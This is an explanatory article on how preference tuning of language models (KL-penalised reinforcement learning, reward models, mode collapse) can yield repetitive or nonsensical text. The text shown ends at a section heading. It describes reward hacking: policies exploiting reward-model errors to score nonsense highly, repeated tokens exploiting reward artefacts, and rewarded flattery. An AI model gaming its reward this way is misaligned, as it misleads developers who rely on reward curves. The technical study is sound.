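# Incoherent text from preference-tuned language models

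## What is incoherent text, and what does preference tuning do to a language model?

Incoherent text is writing that is ungrammatical, or whose sentences are grammatical but make no sense together. Language models are the kind of program behind chat assistants. Late in a model's training, developers use preference tuning to adjust it towards the responses that people prefer, which usually improves its output. OpenAI applied the method to its model GPT-3, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that human raters preferred the tuned model's answers to those of the untuned model of the same size 85% of the time.

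Preference tuning can damage the language it was meant to improve if developers push it too far. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the signs as nonsensical text, repetition, switching into another language, and too many special characters. To understand how preference tuning can both improve and damage text, it helps to start with what a language model computes.

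### Tokens, logits and the probability of a text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's method for GPT-3 followed an earlier experiment by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and the model in that experiment, GPT-2, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, the network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. To turn them into probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts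 again. (Dividing the logits by a number called the temperature, before this step, flattens or sharpens the distribution.)

With a real vocabulary, nearly all tokens have a very small probability at any given point, and these tokens form the tail. Each is negligible alone, but 50,000 tokens with a probability of one in a million each have a combined probability of 5%.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

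π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

In this notation, x is the prompt, y the response, y₁ its first token, and π the policy, the standard name for the language model being tuned. The products shrink very quickly. Ziegler and colleagues had their model write continuations of 24 tokens, and if each token had a probability of one half, a whole continuation would have a probability of about one in 17 million. So sensible text and gibberish both have tiny probabilities, and only the ratio between them is informative. Because the products are so small, engineers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

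A language model is therefore also a single probability distribution over every possible sequence of tokens. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats it this way. Tuning changes a model only by moving probability from some texts to others.

### The pipeline

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. The pretrained model can continue almost any document, but continuing a document is a different task from answering a request. Ouyang and colleagues give this mismatch as the reason for the later stages of training.

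Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good answers. For InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations, and the training set covered some 13,000 prompts. After one pass through the data, the model began to overfit, and its predictions on held-out demonstrations stopped improving. But further passes kept raising the ratings that people gave its answers, so the team ran sixteen. Predicting human text and pleasing human raters had already diverged slightly, though this did no harm at this point.

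People then compare the model's outputs. OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. These comparisons are noisy, since two labellers agreed only about 73% of the time.

The comparisons are used to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, which is higher for the sort of response that people chose. OpenAI built its reward model from a fine-tuned language model by removing the final layer, which produces logits, and training the rest to output one number. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), even when the policy it scored had 175 billion. In a test that split labellers into groups, reward models predicted the choices of the groups they were trained on 72% of the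 time, and the choices of a group they were not trained on 70% of the time. So the reward model predicts a labeller's choices about as reliably as another labeller would, at least on the ordinary responses in that test.

The last stage, reinforcement learning, needs no new human labels. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, while a second copy, the reference model, stays frozen. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The whole response usually gets a single score, so the training signal doesn't show where a text went wrong.

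Accounts of this stage mostly describe two algorithms. One is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between sampling a batch of outputs from the policy and running several rounds of updates on that batch. It clips the ratio of each choice's new probability to its old one, typically at 20% above or below 1, which removes the incentive for a large change based on one batch.

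*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipping but drops its value model, an extra network that estimates how much reward to expect. Instead, GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in the original work, and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Developers now vary this classic order considerably. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the production version as an ongoing process in which the preference data and reward models change along with the policy. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 pipelines follow SFT with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. They then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In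 this training, a program such as a unit test judges the output, whereas in preference tuning the judge is itself learned, as Verma (2026) explains in *What Broke & Why*, an engineer's account of failed training runs. Frontier developers still use learned preferences. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for reinforcement learning among the model's training text.

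### The objective

In its standard form, the reinforcement learning stage adjusts the policy to maximise this quantity:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy, reference)

The prompt x comes from a training set, and the policy itself writes the response y. The reward model's score for the pair is r(x, y), and E stands for the average over many prompts and responses. The second term is the KL penalty. KL(policy, reference) is the KL divergence, the average of

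log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

over responses that the policy writes, where π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives to the same response. The divergence is zero when the two models agree completely, and it becomes large when the policy often writes things to which the reference model gives a low probability. The coefficient β is a positive number that sets the price of departure. Korbak and colleagues read it as an exchange rate: how much extra reward it takes to justify a given distance from the reference model. (What the best possible policy under this objective looks like is a question for the next section.)

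Suppose a response has 24 tokens and the policy gives each of them twice the probability that the reference model does. The log ratio is then 24 × ln 2, or about 16.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With β at 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries of news articles, the penalty is about 1.7. They had scaled their rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 over the original model's outputs, so this response would need a reward about 1.7 standard deviations higher to offset the penalty. The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

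For another task, cheerful continuations of stories, the same team adjusted β during training to keep the divergence at 10 nats. Over 24 tokens, this means the policy gives the tokens it generates, on geometric average, about one and a half times the probability that the reference model gives them. Labellers preferred the result to the original model's text in 88% of comparisons.

PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward token by token, while GRPO adds it directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a term that rewards the policy for giving high probability to ordinary pretraining text. They wanted it to reverse drops in scores on standard language benchmarks that had appeared during tuning. Lambert describes such a term as a way to maintain textual coherence.

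Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied and within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. The third reason, and the most important for incoherent text, is "to encourage coherence and topicality" in the storytelling tasks. The labellers in those tasks judged style, that is, how happy or vivid a continuation was, so the reward largely didn't measure whether the language was good.

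Most implementations of preference tuning still include the penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert, but reinforcement learning on language models does not require it. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) trained a model for science and mathematics problems without the penalty because the policy and the reference model together did not fit into the memory of the two processors used. The reward was for accuracy and format, so this was not preference tuning, but any small team could run into the same memory limit.

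### Broken form, broken sense, and sameness

People use "incoherent", "collapsed" and "degenerate" loosely for at least three different ways these runs go wrong. The examples that follow are invented answers to an invented question about how to keep fresh basil.

In syntactic breakdown, the words, grammar, script or punctuation are wrong, as in "Basil stems the put in in glasss, wasser ;; keeply of of fresh fresh fresh." A reader can see that this is broken without knowing the question.

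Semantic breakdown leaves the grammar intact, as in "Stand the basil in water. Because it is now dry, the water must be older than the leaves, and trains to Genoa accept it on Sundays." The clauses contradict each other, do not connect or have no bearing on the prompt, which a reader can notice only by reading for meaning. The broader term degenerate text covers output that has broken down as language, such as loops, word salad and strings of unrelated tokens. Some cases are hard to classify as a failure of form or of meaning, such as a correct sentence repeated forty times, but most are clear.

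The third outcome is harder to spot because the answer has nothing wrong with it: "Great question! Fresh basil loves a little care. Stand the stems in a glass of water and enjoy the wonderful aroma for days." But if a hundred draws from the policy give this answer almost word for word, or if a question about a rusty bicycle chain also brings up the wonderful aroma, the policy has undergone distribution collapse, which means that its probability has concentrated on a small set of outputs. Unlike breakdown, which is a property of a text, collapse is a property of the distribution, so no single sample can establish it. The two can occur together, as in a policy that has collapsed onto "fresh fresh fresh", and Korbak and colleagues describe collapse in practice as a loss of both fluency and diversity.

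All of these differ from hallucination, which is fluent falsehood: "Basil keeps for nine weeks in plain water, as the Leeds Herb Institute showed in 1987." The sentence is grammatical, makes sense and answers the question, but it is false and the institute does not exist. Ouyang and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for information that a model makes up on tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, such as summarising. Preference tuning lowered the rate of such inventions from 41% for GPT-3 to 21% for the tuned models. This drop is weak evidence that the language is coherent, because a response can be free of invented facts and still be word salad. Lambert's signs of over-optimisation also include mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow to a wildly wrong answer. That is a failure of training, but it is closer to falsehood than to incoherence.

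### What the reward measures

The number that training maximises does not measure any of these distinctions. In a controlled version of their experiment, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human judges with a classifier they had trained on Amazon reviews to tell positive from negative. The reward was the classifier's log odds that a text was positive. They had not trained the classifier to tell sentences from jumbled words, and they state that maximising this reward without a constraint would lead to incoherent continuations. Even with the KL penalty, their results showed that the further they let the policy move from the reference model, the higher the reward and the less natural the samples.

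Human preferences carry more information than a sentiment score, and to some extent they must include a preference for readable text. But the labellers in these experiments compared samples from models that could already write, so their choices mostly recorded which of several readable answers was better. They rarely had to judge how bad a string of unrelated tokens would be.

A rising reward also does not guarantee improvement when the judge is a program. Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Correctness declined in that run, not fluency, so the case is only a parallel, but an engineer doing preference tuning faces the same problem. The training curve shows only the reward, which is not a measure of language, so it can rise in the same way whether the responses are getting better or becoming incoherent. A plot of the KL divergence shows how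 far the policy has moved, but not whether its text is any good.

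## Why does maximising reward collapse the distribution of outputs?

Reward models score language imperfectly, but a policy trained only to maximise reward would shrink to a few outputs even if the scores were perfect. Korbak and colleagues show this with a short argument about the policy's average reward, which is the objective that remains when the KL penalty is removed.

Two good answers to the question about fresh basil are to stand the stems in a glass of water (A) and to wrap the leaves in a damp cloth (B). Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.9, and the reference model writes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.399. The remaining 0.001 belongs to a third answer, discussed later. Each percentage point of probability that moves from B to A raises the average reward by 0.001. This stays true however little probability B has left, so the average is highest when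 the policy writes A every time. The same holds for any number of texts, because an average equals its largest value only when all smaller values have zero weight. If several texts tie for the highest reward, an optimal policy can divide the probability among them in any way, but all other texts get none.

Korbak and colleagues rule out both poor exploration, meaning that training never sampled the alternatives, and a wrong reward as the root cause of this collapse. Even if training sampled every possible text equally often, producing only A would still maximise the average reward. And if the reward matched human preferences exactly, so that A really was the best possible answer, the optimum would still be a model that gives only A. A better reward model therefore does not cure distribution collapse.

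Collapse onto a single text produces gibberish only if the reward is also wrong, because a correct reward is highest for a good text. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) mentions that a model tuned only to avoid toxic language can end up producing a single sequence that is nonsensical but not toxic.

Korbak and colleagues accept that there is a case for producing only a single best answer in translation and summarising. But they point out that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's most probable output is often poor. Methods that compare many samples can do better. One of them, self-consistency, samples several chains of reasoning and takes the answer that most of them reach, which doesn't help if every sample is the same.

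### The best policy under a KL penalty

With the KL penalty, the optimum is no longer a single text. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the best possible policy π* is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The formula multiplies each text's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the text's reward. Z is the sum of these products over all possible texts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

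Ziegler and colleagues stated this formula in 2019 without deriving it. The proof by Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues is short. Take any policy π and compare it with π* on a text y:

log π(y) − log π*(y) = log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β + log Z

Now average both sides over the texts that π writes. The left side becomes KL(π, π*), the divergence of the policy from π*. On the right, the first three terms become the penalised objective, which we can call J(π), divided by −β. Rearranging gives

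J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum, and maximising the penalised reward means fitting the policy to π*. Better training therefore brings the policy closer to π* even if π* is a bad distribution.

Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes how the penalty changes the reward. The penalised objective is the average of an adjusted reward, r(y) + β(log π_ref(y) − log π(y)). The adjustment favours texts that are likely under the reference model, which are mostly fluent, and texts that the policy rarely produces. As the policy gives an answer more probability, that answer's adjusted reward falls. At the optimum, all texts have the same adjusted reward, so shifting probability further does not help. In standard reinforcement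 learning the reward does not depend on the policy, so Korbak argues that maximising the penalised objective is not really standard reinforcement learning.

### Tuning as Bayesian updating

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and then rescales the result. Korbak and colleagues interpret the reference model as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence from the reward, and π* as the posterior.

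Their example is a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model writes one text 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. The first has a 90% chance of being inoffensive and the second 30%. Multiplying each text's two probabilities gives 0.54 and 0.12, so the posterior gives the texts about 82% and 18%. By Bayes' rule, these are the probabilities of each text given that the output is inoffensive, so the second text becomes less likely but is still possible.

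Dividing the reward by β raises the evidence to the power 1/β. Setting β to 0.01 therefore amounts to counting the same piece of evidence a hundred times, which turns a mild preference into near certainty.

This reading is useful in practice because it separates choosing a target distribution from reaching it. A run can fail because the target is wrong or because training does not get close to it. Exponentiating the reward is only one way to define a target. For a strict rule such as a ban on swearing, a developer could instead multiply the reference probability of each text by 0 if it contains swearing and by 1 if it does not. This would rule out the forbidden texts and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

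Korbak and colleagues go further and credit the success of preference tuning to the penalty rather than the maximisation of reward. They argue that reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty, while generative distributional control, which fits a model to a target distribution without maximising a reward, works about as well as the penalised version. This is a good argument for having a target distribution, but it does not establish that the target is varied at the values of β that developers use. Korbak and colleagues also concede that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on choosing such settings.

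### How strongly the optimum favours a higher score

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examined how varied the target is by comparing two outputs at a time. Z then cancels, which leaves

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

For the two basil answers, the reference odds are about 1.5 to 1 in favour of A, and A's reward is 0.1 higher. With β at 1, the odds at the optimum are only about 1.7 to 1. They rise to about 4 to 1 with β at 0.1, and to about 18 to 1 at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*. At 0.01 they are about 33,000 to 1, although the reward model scored B almost as highly as A.

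GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that value, if two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward one e¹⁰⁰ times as likely at the optimum, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³ (the paper prints 2.6 × 10⁴³). A gap that small could easily be noise in the reward model. The optimum with the penalty is then practically the same single text as without it.

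When the output with the higher reward has the lower reference probability, β determines which of the two becomes more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a small simulation with a vocabulary of 100 tokens. One group of good outputs had a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 under the reference policy, and another had a reward of 1.0 and a log probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely when β is 0.25/1.9, or about 0.132. In the simulation, the more likely group did change between β values of 0.15 and 0.10.

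If two outputs have equal rewards, the last term of the formula is zero and β drops out. This is usual in mathematics problems, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong answer gets 0. If the reference model writes one correct solution fifteen times as often as another, the optimal model does too, however strong the penalty is.

GX-Chen and colleagues treat both cases as mode collapse, the more common name for distribution collapse. The ICLR 2026 conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), likewise describes targets "whose mass concentrates on a single high-reward region" under common settings. But a low β creates a concentration that the reference model did not have, while equal rewards only preserve the reference model's existing imbalance between good answers.

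### When one of the outputs is nonsense

So far every output has been a good one. The third answer, C, is "fresh fresh fresh". The reference model writes it once in a thousand draws, and the reward model misjudges it at 5. (How a reward model can make such a mistake is the subject of the next section.)

With β at 1, the products in the formula are 0.6 × e¹ = 1.631 for A, 0.399 × e^0.9 = 0.981 for B and 0.001 × e⁵ = 0.148 for C, the nonsense output. They add up to 2.761, so C has 5.4% of the probability. Halving β doubles the exponents, so the products become 4.433, 2.414 and 22.026, and C's probability rises to 76.3%.

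| | A | B | C (nonsense) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.96 |
| β = 2 | 60.8% | 38.5% | 0.7% | 0.99 |
| β = 1 | 59.1% | 35.5% | 5.4% | 1.18 |
| β = 0.5 | 15.4% | 8.4% | 76.3% | 4.04 |
| β = 0.1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 100% | 5.00 |

The change is abrupt. C overtakes A when β falls below about 0.63, and at 0.5 it makes up three quarters of the output. Between β = 1 and β = 0.5, the average reward rises from 1.18 to 4.04, which would look like a great success on a training curve.

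This is also the correct solution to the problem the developer set. At β = 0.5, the optimum diverges from the reference model by 4.72 nats, so its penalty is 2.36 and its net reward is 1.68. The best policy that never writes C has a net reward of only 0.96. The penalty discourages nonsense, but the misjudged reward is large enough to outweigh it.

Some researchers nevertheless describe the penalty as a guarantee against collapse. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained one model to write deceptive errors and another to detect them, with a KL penalty and a bonus for randomness on both. They prove that if the reference policy gives every output a nonzero probability, so does π*. They conclude from this property, called full support, that the generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

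The proof is correct, since an exponential is never zero, but we can infer very little from full support about what a policy writes. At β = 0.1, the two good basil answers together have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, so a user would have to draw some 300 trillion answers to expect one of them. Full support does not even require a penalty, because the step that turns logits into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Juneja and colleagues themselves remark that the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs as β approaches zero. A penalty can keep the distribution broad, but only if β is large enough relative to the reward gaps.

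Real gibberish is often much less likely than C under the reference model, so the penalty protects against it more strongly. Suppose the reference model gives each token in a nonsensical 24-token string a hundredth of the probability it gives each token in a sensible one. The gap in log probability is then 24 × ln 100, or about 110 nats. With β at 0.1, the nonsense would need a reward about 11 points higher to offset this gap, which is a huge error if rewards have a standard deviation of 1. With β at 0.01 it would need only 1.1 points, and with β at 0.001 about a tenth of a point.

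Some developers hope to avoid collapse by turning the divergence around. The usual penalty averages over texts that the policy writes, and researchers call it the reverse KL. The forward KL averages over texts that the reference model writes, and it has a reputation for keeping a model's outputs broad. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with this penalty the optimum is

β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, above the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This optimum too can be broad or narrow depending on β, and it also leaves the odds between equally rewarded outputs unchanged. For the three basil answers it is worse at β = 1, where it gives nonsense about 75% instead of 5.4%. The forward KL mainly penalises a policy for dropping what the reference model writes, and much less for adding what it hardly ever writes.

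### Rescaling the reward to keep good alternatives

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the reward so that the target is varied from the start. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), needs a threshold above which an output counts as good. In each batch, it picks as an anchor the good output z with the highest probability under the reference model. Every good output y then receives the reward

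r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

while outputs below the threshold keep their own. The second term exactly offsets the lower reference probability of y, so at the optimum all good outputs are equally likely.

If A and B are the only outputs, the threshold is 0.9 and β is 0.01, then A is the anchor and B's reward rises from 0.9 to about 1.004. This small increase turns odds of 33,000 to 1 in favour of A into an even split.

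In their first experiment with a language model, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave every correctly formatted answer the same reward. With the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still produced the two numbers about equally often.

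A test on creative questions is closer to preference tuning. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a learned reward model, and scored the result with a different reward model. MARA with the usual reverse KL scored 1.45, against 1.32 for GRPO and 1.28 for RLOO, a similar algorithm. MARA with forward KL scored 1.60. The number of functionally distinct answers was 4.14 for reverse-KL MARA, 4.62 for forward-KL MARA, 3.96 for GRPO and 3.88 for RLOO. The standard errors were around 0.25, so only the forward version stands out. MARA did no better than the other methods on a measure of diversity in meaning, and all of them scored below the untuned model.

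In a third experiment, MARA replaced the reward in REINVENT, an established method for generating candidate drug molecules. On one task it found an average of 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 using the original reward, while broader measures of chemical variety were about the same. Overall, the evidence that MARA preserves a variety of good answers is strong when those answers are few and known, but modest for open-ended text.

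MARA does not protect against nonsense that the reward model scores highly. C's reward of 5 is above the threshold, so MARA would treat it as good and give each of the three basil answers a third of the probability. A one-third chance of producing C is better than 76.3%, but far worse than the 5.4% that the ordinary objective gives at β = 1.

### Does the expected reward itself drive collapse?

In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, both answers earned the same reward, so the best policy should have kept the base model's odds between them. Yet nearly every run settled on a single number, and apparently a few settled on the less likely one. Unless the base model's odds were already extreme, something during training must have pushed the model towards a single answer.

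Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a mechanism. They analyse a policy with one logit for each outcome and let it climb towards a higher average reward in very small steps, without a KL penalty. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and its advantage aᵢ is its reward minus the current average, then the odds between two outcomes change at the rate

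d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ·aᵢ − pⱼ·aⱼ

The policy trains on its own samples, so it reinforces a common outcome more often than a rare one, and each outcome's update is its advantage multiplied by its probability. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 50% and 30%, and wrong answers make up the rest. With rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the average reward is 0.8 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. Their updates are 0.10 and 0.06, so the gap between their probabilities widens even though they earn the same reward.

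In another demonstration, Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. During GRPO training, the policy reached both endpoints early on but soon went almost exclusively to the one with more paths, despite a bonus for randomness. Poor exploration cannot explain this, since the policy had already visited the other endpoint.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable under expected reward, whatever the exploration strategy, randomness bonus or KL penalty. Their theorem does not support so broad a claim. If all outcomes have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy does not change, so the pressure to collapse requires some outcome with lower reward, and it weakens as that outcome disappears. The average reward is also the same for any split between two equally good answers, so in this case the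 pressure comes from how gradient ascent updates the policy, not from the objective alone. Adding a KL penalty changes the objective, and the odds at the new optimum are finite and given by the log-ratio formula. The paper's more careful statement, that the penalty opposes the pressure to collapse and needs tuning to do so, is easier to defend.

Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. This cancels the multiplier, so training stops changing the probabilities once they are proportional to the rewards. If A and B are the only outcomes, their probabilities settle at about 53% and 47%. Their version of GRPO estimates each probability from how often the outcome occurs in the sampled group, and sets a minimum value so that rare outcomes do not get enormous weights.

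Sinha and colleagues tested it with Gemma-3 4B on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have several known solutions. All methods had a KL penalty. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it raised the share of valid solutions that the tuned model could produce from 16% to 44% on puzzles about cause and effect, from 32% to 90% on reconstructing 3D shapes, and from 10% to 61% on logical expressions. The method is sensitive to its settings. On the cause-and-effect puzzles, 44% was the best result from fifteen combinations of group size and minimum probability, and the worst was 18%.

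The method is harder to apply to ordinary prose. Nearly every sampled response is worded differently, so unless someone first decides which responses count as the same outcome, each occurs once in its group and all get the same correction. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates become noisy when there are many possible outcomes.

A misjudged reward is also a problem when probabilities are proportional to rewards. If three answers had rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 5, and the 5 went to nonsense, nonsense would get 72% of the probability. That figure depends on where the reward scale has its zero, which is arbitrary because a reward model learns only from the differences between scores. Adding 10 to all three scores would reduce the share of nonsense to 41% without changing how the answers rank. Under the KL penalty, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimum, because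 the constant cancels out.

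## Why can a reward model give nonsense a high score?

The basil example assumed a reward of 5 for "fresh fresh fresh". Real reward models can make similar errors because they learn from comparisons between responses. These comparisons do not determine where zero lies on the reward scale, and they barely constrain the score of a text unlike any that people have compared.

### The Bradley–Terry model

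Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers response a to response b when both answer the same prompt x:

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. The two good basil answers, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, come out at 52.5% for the first. For each comparison in the data, the loss is

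−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

so training widens the gap between the response that the labeller chose and the one the labeller rejected.

Only the difference between the two rewards appears in this loss. If we add 100 to every reward, no prediction changes. We can even add 100 to all answers about basil and subtract 40 from all answers about bicycle chains, because both responses in a comparison belong to the same prompt and the constant c(x) cancels:

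[r(x, a) + c(x)] − [r(x, b) + c(x)] = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues call the Bradley–Terry model underdetermined because for every reward model, there are others that fit the data equally well. More data does not remove this ambiguity. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons the estimate converges to the true reward, but only up to an additive constant.

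The sign of a reward therefore has no meaning by itself. A reward model that gave the two good basil answers −99.0 and −99.1 would make the same prediction about them as before. Comparing rewards across prompts is just as doubtful. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code, which provides no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. Labellers also have no way to record that both responses are terrible. If they pick the less broken of two broken answers, their choice looks the same in the data as a choice between two excellent ones.

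The arbitrary zero does little harm to tuning, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy under the KL penalty. The constant also cancels out when GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, as *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) points out. The damage in the basil example came from scoring "fresh fresh fresh" 4 points above the best real answer. By the formula, a gap that size means people are predicted to choose the nonsense 98% of the time. No labeller saw that pair, so nothing in the data contradicted the prediction.

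### What centring repairs

Developers can set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the answers written by labellers averaged 0. A positive score roughly means that a response beats a typical human demonstration. But they applied the same shift to every prompt, so each prompt's own constant remained.

Eisenstein and colleagues instead added a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero. They did this because they planned to combine the scores of several reward models, and a median or minimum is meaningless if each model has a different zero point for each prompt.

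A third method, centring, subtracts the average score of reference responses to the same prompt from each response's score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested it in *Poolwise* on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. They pooled the responses to 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest reward model scores. With the raw scores of six open reward models, the kept responses had average helpfulness ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Centring lowered the average rating for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

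Centring never changes the order of responses to the same prompt, so the drop in performance must come from comparisons between prompts. The raw scores contained some information about which prompts had better answers, and centring removed it. The training loss doesn't determine the zero point of each prompt's scores, but the zero point a network learns is apparently not pure noise.

Ratings of single responses set the absolute level of a reward model's scores more directly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise matched reward models with and without the average rating for each prompt. At the larger of two sizes, the models with the correct averages selected responses rated about 0.12 points higher, although the models without them ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also adds judgments about single responses,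 because comparisons alone cannot determine the absolute level.

Centring the scores doesn't fix the problem, because it subtracts the same constant from each one. If nonsense scores 5 and two other responses score 1.0 and 0.9, the nonsense stays 4 points ahead of the next highest response. Ratings could help, but only if people had rated some nonsense.

### Scores outside the comparisons

Labellers mostly choose between readable texts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), they compared Reddit post summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, the original posters and various baseline systems. A reward model is trained on these choices, so it has to extrapolate when it scores any other kind of text, including nonsense.

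Each training step raises the score of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. All other scores change only because they depend on the same parameters. A meaningless string gets a lower score if it resembles rejected text in some way the network has learned to use, but the loss does not penalize text for being meaningless. Comparisons can cover only a tiny fraction of what a model could write. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10¹¹³ strings of 24 tokens, while one of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's training sets had 6,667 comparisons.

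The loss sets no upper limit on the scores either. In most preference datasets each comparison occurs once, with a definite winner, so widening the gap between the two scores always reduces the loss. *ResponseRank* notes that this could in theory push score differences towards infinity, and credits the smoothness of neural networks with keeping them finite.

Eisenstein and colleagues showed that reward models trained on the same data can score the same outputs differently. They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes and fine-tuned every copy five times. The resulting 25 reward models for each task and size differed only in their random seeds. They were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For the largest size on Reddit summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining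 runs each picked the best of 16 sampled outputs, they disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning reduced agreement further, especially with a weak KL penalty. A reward model's scores for the policy's new outputs therefore depended partly on its random seed.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward-model generalisation gap, in which a reward model predicts preferences less well on the tuned policy's responses than on the responses that people compared. In *Lecture 9* of his course on preference tuning, Lambert describes overoptimisation as a measurement problem rather than a generalisation problem. Overoptimisation means continuing to train after a higher reward stops bringing better text.

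A reward model can give bad text a high score because labellers prefer that text or because the model predicts their choices wrongly. If labellers like flattery, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reward flattery, and the measure itself is at fault. But no labeller would choose "fresh fresh fresh", so a high score for it must be a wrong prediction. Lambert's examples of overoptimisation include repeated rare tokens that exploit artefacts of reward-model training, and these look much more like failures of generalisation.

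Extrapolation does not necessarily favour nonsense. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, which has learned a great deal about what readable text looks like, so one would expect the reward model to give gibberish low scores, and for most gibberish it does.

### A search for gibberish with high scores

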